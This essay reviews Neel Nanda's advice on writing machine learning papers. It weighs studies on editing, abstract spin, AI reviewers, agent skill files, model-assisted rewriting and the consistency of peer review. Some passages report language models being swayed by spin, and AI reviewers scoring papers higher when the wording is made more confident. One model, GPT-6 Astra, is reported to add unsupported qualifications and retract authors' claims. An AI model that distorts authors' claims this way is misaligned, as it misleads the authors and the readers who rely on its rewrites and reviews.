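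Other correlations go against Nanda's advice. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used the same formula on preprints from many fields. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of AI help, and a lower chance among papers that did. The pattern also held for reviewers' scores on 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Perhaps complex prose used to be a sign of expertise and AI has made it easy to produce, but careful authors may also work on complicated subjects.

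*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) used an experiment to separate the effect of the writing from that of the research. Two professional editors spent six hours in total on each of 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction, without changing the content. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, and never saw both versions of the same paper.

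They rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations better overall, or 0.4 points on an 11-point scale. They put their chance of accepting a paper for a conference at about 59% for the originals and 8.4 percentage points higher for the edited versions. That gain was 11.1 points for the worse-written half of the papers and 5.8 for the better-written half. The 5.8-point gain could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the gains in the two halves really differ.

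This is the best evidence for spending time on the opening parts. The economists took a median of four and a half minutes per paper, so they read much as Nanda supposes most people do. But Feld and colleagues didn't test editing the methods and results instead, so the experiment can't show that time is better spent on the opening. Most of the students were not native English speakers, and two of the three authors worked for the company that did the editing. The editors' guideline also included removing needless hedging, so some of the gain may have come from the papers sounding more certain.

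### When polish misleads

If most people read only the abstract, authors can also mislead most people there. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron and colleagues tested how spin affects clinicians. They took abstracts with spun conclusions from cancer trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcome, and rewrote them without the spin. One original abstract concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator. The rewritten version reported the same main result but said the treatment was not more effective.

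The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment in which 300 clinicians each read one abstract, half with spin and half without. Clinicians who read a spun abstract rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 out of 10 on average, against 2.9 for the others. They also rated the trial as less rigorous, at 4.5 against 5.1, so they seem to have noticed a problem but still thought better of the treatment. The difference in perceived benefit is modest and its size uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35 points. Some of the abstracts rewritten to remove spin also restored results that the originals had left out, so the experiment didn't test tone alone.

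Language models that summarise papers may make this worse. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the same abstracts to 22 models, now fairly old, and spin swayed all of them more than it had swayed the clinicians. The spin also carried over into the plain-language summaries the models wrote, though some models could identify spin very well when asked to look for it.

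Machine learning authors have a similar temptation if an AI system reviews their paper. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had a model reword 504 conference submissions to sound more or less confident, with instructions not to change the science. AI reviewers consistently preferred the confident versions, while it mattered much less whether the English resembled a native speaker's. This is only limited evidence against Nanda's advice to state doubts openly, because the less confident versions hedged far more than researchers normally do. They had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. An author who states a real doubt once, next to the claim it affects, is probably penalized much less.

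## How the post was received, and where other researchers disagree

The post drew little public discussion. By 13 April 2026, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* had 32 karma, a score based on readers' votes, and no comments on the Alignment Forum. The EA Forum copy also had no comments. On LessWrong, a reader thanked Nanda and asked for examples of papers that apply simple techniques carefully, because Nanda says these are often the best papers but names none at that point. The instructions that people now write for AI agents are clearer evidence of the guide's use than comment counts, because readers can follow a guide without commenting on it.

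### Skill files for AI agents

On 11 January 2026, the researcher Maksym Andriushchenko posted a skill file for Anthropic's model Claude on GitHub, under the username max-andr. A skill file contains instructions that an AI agent loads before doing a particular kind of task. Andriushchenko's file, *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide* (2026), combines Nanda's advice with that of Ethan Perez, Jakob Foerster and Jacob Steinhardt. It opens with Nanda's advice to build a paper around one to three claims, in almost his own words. Another GitHub user copied the file the same day.

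Andriushchenko's guide shortens Nanda's advice and loses some of its meaning. Nanda prefers successful predictions, but one line of the guide reverses this by ranking results obtained before the claim above "post-hoc interpretations", even though an author can fit a claim to results that already exist. The guide also keeps hedged claims on Nanda's list, but later says that authors should almost always drop words like "may". An author can do both by stating the doubt once, as in "there is suggestive evidence that", and cutting every other "may". The guide doesn't explain this, so an agent using it has to work it out.

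Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, comes with a longer skill file, Orchestra Research's *Research Paper Writing*. It credits Nanda for "the narrative" and treats this as the file's most important idea. It also includes his rule about splitting writing time equally, which doesn't fit software that can draft a section in minutes. Tessl's *ML Paper Writing for Top AI Conferences* and SkillsCat's page of the same name offer a related skill file that also names Nanda. These listings make the advice easy to install, but they don't show how many papers it has influenced.

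Nanda suggests asking a model for a first draft only to get past writer's block. He says the draft may contain a good idea, and a poor draft can annoy an author into writing, but he warns against just copying it into the paper. Orchestra Research tells the agent to "deliver complete drafts, not questions", starting with the abstract. Andriushchenko leaves out Nanda's warning.

Nanda says he has often properly understood an idea only after writing it up, a benefit researchers may lose if an agent does the drafting. Six months before Nanda's post, Sebastian Farquhar, also of Google DeepMind, made the point more strongly in *How to Write ML Papers* (2024). He argued that almost nobody should draft with a language model, since good writers are better than the models, bad writers need the practice, and both learn about their work by describing it. One Columbia University lab's *Lab Policy on AI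 in Writing & Communication* requires members to write all first drafts of papers without AI. Farquhar's argument about learning still applies, though his complaint that models write preachy, long-winded text may be out of date.

### What AI help does to a draft

Expert advice seems to improve a model's comments on a paper. *PaperMentor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that comments on drafts in Overleaf, an online editor, and leaves all the rewriting to the authors. The tool runs twelve agents, including one for the abstract and one for the methods, and gives each the relevant parts of a library of more than 40 skill files. The library draws on published guides, including Foerster's but not Nanda's.

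To test the library, the team asked 14 researchers, from undergraduates to PhD students, to judge comments on papers drawn from a set of 80. Half the comments came from PaperMentor and half from the same model without the library, and the two kinds looked identical. The researchers rated 67.5% of PaperMentor's comments as valid, 6.5 percentage points higher than for the model without the library. They rated 90.6% as actionable, 4.1 points higher, and 90.0% as concise, 7.3 points lower.

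These are modest gains, and about a third of the comments were still invalid. In some, the agent flagged a definition as missing because it hadn't seen the section that contained it. The library also draws on 32 published papers and 350 conference reviews, so the writing advice may account for only part of the gains. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the papers got better.

Letting a model rewrite the text is riskier. For *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise each one to hold up under peer review. They counted qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported. In paragraphs analysing results, the original text had 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's revisions and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's.

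GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. For example, one paper's readability scores confirmed that one group of summaries simplified the text more, but the model wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

How often the models added unsupported qualifications depended heavily on the prompt. None did so when asked only to polish the text. These qualifications appeared when the prompt asked for scientific accuracy, and were most common when it asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Two PhD students checked some of the rewrites from this last prompt against the full papers. They agreed that 18 of GPT-6 Astra's changes were retractions, and both considered 13 of these warranted and only one unnecessary. Of 60 added qualifications from three models, both students considered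 only 16 warranted and 36 redundant.

AI reviewers nevertheless lowered the overall score by 0.82 points out of 10 when the team removed only the qualifications. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's defensive rewrites harder to read than its polished versions and thought the authors sounded less certain, though they answered every comprehension question correctly for both. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, AI reviewers had preferred confident wording. Perhaps AI reviewers mark down general hesitation but reward anything that looks like a stated limitation.

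Nanda's advice to assume a mistake, look for holes and discuss limitations at length is close to the requests that triggered this behaviour. The models in the study saw only one paragraph at a time, and an agent that could see all the results might qualify claims more sensibly. Until someone tests that, it seems safer to ask a model which claims are too strong, since the models' retractions were mostly right, and to leave the rewording to the author.

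### Where the advisers differ

Nicholas Carlini, a security and machine learning researcher with several best paper awards, published his own guide, *How to win a best paper award*, in March 2026. The table compares it with the advice of Nanda, Farquhar and Foerster. Those three guides are not independent of each other, since Nanda commented on a draft of Farquhar's, and Nanda and Farquhar both recommend Foerster's *How to ML Paper*, a short checklist of sections and common mistakes.

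| | Nanda | Carlini | Farquhar | Foerster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main points | One to three claims | Exactly one idea | Two to four contributions | A list of contributions, no number given |
| First sentence of the abstract | An uncontroversial fact that places the paper | Usually the topic | What the authors achieved | What the authors are trying to do and why it matters |
| Doubts | Hedged claims are fine | No hedging in the abstract | Some boosting in the introduction, honesty in the discussion | No overly broad claims |
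| Conclusion | Often useless | Says why the work matters | Mostly unnecessary | Brief recap and future work |

Carlini wants a paper to have one idea, and Nanda limits it to three claims, both because readers forget. Carlini thinks that if a paper has several ideas, readers will remember none of them. But a claim is smaller than an idea. "This lie detector works, it beats the best baseline, and it fails on short answers" makes three claims about one idea, and neither Carlini nor Nanda would object to it.

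Nanda and Carlini would probably disagree about whether the grokking paper should make two claims, since Carlini tells authors with several ideas to pick one. A memory test could settle this. Some researchers would read the full paper and others a version cut to one claim, and a week later all of them would say what they remembered. If the first group recalled both claims about as well as the second recalled its one, Nanda's looser limit would be fine.

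Carlini and Nanda differ on hedging mainly when the evidence is weak. Both accept that an abstract loses nuance, and Carlini tells authors to state a clean but true version of the result, because everyone knows an abstract has only a few sentences. When the evidence is weak, Nanda would let authors call their work a preliminary step. Carlini would rather they improved the evidence, and he has spent several hours on extra work just to change a "sometimes" to "usually". He also abandons papers that won't have much impact. That suits him because he starts about five times as many papers as he finishes, but a student with one project and a deadline next month can't do the same.

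Farquhar disagrees with Nanda more here. He thinks an introduction can be "a little boosterish" as long as the authors admit the problems in the discussion section. But he also says that most people will never read past the abstract, so few would see the admission. The experiment on spin in cancer trials gives Nanda some support, since clinicians who read an abstract with spin had a higher opinion of the treatment. A closer test for machine learning would be to show researchers an abstract with or without a sentence on the strength of the evidence, and ask them how likely the result is to replicate.

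Researchers disagree more directly about how to open an abstract. Farquhar begins with "We introduce" or "We prove", while Nanda first tells readers which part of the field they are in. Orchestra Research, which uses Farquhar's formula, tells its agent to delete openings about the remarkable success of large language models. Nanda's sample opening is fairly close to these, since it says that thinking models have recently become state of the art. When Carlini looked back at his most important papers, he found he had usually started with the topic, but had started with the result if the topic was very broad or the audience very specialised. Carlini's approach is probably the best, because only non-specialists need the topic introduced.

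Nanda and Carlini both dislike conclusions that summarize what the reader has just read, though their advice on conclusions sounds opposed. Carlini wants the conclusion to answer "so what?", while Nanda puts that answer in the introduction and discussion. Neither would want Foerster's brief recap. Farquhar's only argument for a recap is that some readers skip straight to the conclusion. Eye tracking could show how many do. Carlini often writes a best-case conclusion before he starts the research, and drops the project if that conclusion would only repeat the results. This seems useful even for authors who later follow Nanda and leave the section out.

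### Good science and accepted papers

Carlini, like Nanda, advises against starting a project to get a conference paper. Nanda waits until the end to tailor a paper to reviewers, partly because he thinks they favour work that feels novel and shiny, and are biased against work that feels weird or challenges their beliefs.

He adds that rigorous randomised trials have shown this, and links to *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by that year's programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues. They gave the full results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

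The chairs chose 10% of submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees, without telling the committees about the experiment. After early withdrawals and rejections, 882 papers remained. One committee accepted 206 and the other accepted 195, but they both accepted only 99 of the same papers. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, and on average each rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted.

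Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and 77.3% of the papers accepted by one would have been rejected by the other. The real process was clearly better than chance, though not by as much as authors might hope. When the chairs surveyed people who had handled the disputed papers, 48% of the answers described a paper that could have gone either way.

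These figures measure inconsistency, and they don't show what reviewers like. The chairs didn't rate how novel or shiny the papers were. If all reviewers shared a strong taste for shiny work, the two committees would have agreed more often. Nanda may be right about the bias, but this experiment isn't evidence for it.

Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *The Review Lottery* (2026) again measures inconsistency. It estimates the noise in ICLR reviewing from 2017 to 2025, and its simulated committees disagreed about as often as the real ones had at NeurIPS in 2021. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), Jung, Pyeon and colleagues studied more than 28,000 ICLR submissions and found that factors beyond novelty significantly affected acceptance, but this leaves open how much novelty itself helps.

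*From Replication to Redesign* (2025) is more relevant to the question. It compares the papers that human reviewers placed in the top tiers with those that a GPT-based system ranked highest, measuring how unusual each paper was by the distance between its abstract and the nearest other abstract at the same conference. The human choices were more unusual by this measure. But the GPT system may have ranked papers on familiar topics higher, and a paper on an unusual topic can still make a modest claim.

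Carlini believes that marginal, boring papers are more likely to get in than interesting ones, which is nearly the opposite of Nanda's complaint about shininess. Reviewers had rejected most of Carlini's prizewinning papers at least once, and one four times. But these papers all eventually succeeded, so they can't show how reviewers treat unusual work in general. He and Nanda could both be right if reviewers want papers that look new but don't conflict with what they already believe. Researchers could test this by writing up the same results as a new method, a careful check of an old one, and a challenge to the accepted view, then assigning the versions to reviewers at random.

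Whatever reviewers like, the randomness of their decisions is a reason to resubmit a rejected paper. If decisions were independent, a paper with a 50% chance at each conference would have a seven-in-eight chance of getting in within three tries. Most papers have worse odds, and authors tend to overestimate them. In 2021 the median author put the chance of acceptance at about 70%, when the real rate was about 26%. Each try also takes around four months, which is a long time for someone on a short stipend.

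Improving the presentation at the end can help such a person, as the editing experiment with economics papers suggests, but it can't change what the project was about. If the project was a careful replication, the paper will still report a replication, and Nanda thinks many reviewers undervalue those. He advises beginners to choose projects whose narrative will be obvious, such as showing that a method beats the best existing one on a given measure. This is in some tension with his warning against aiming for a conference paper from the first day. It is probably still good advice for a beginner who needs a paper accepted, provided they report the result even if the new method loses.
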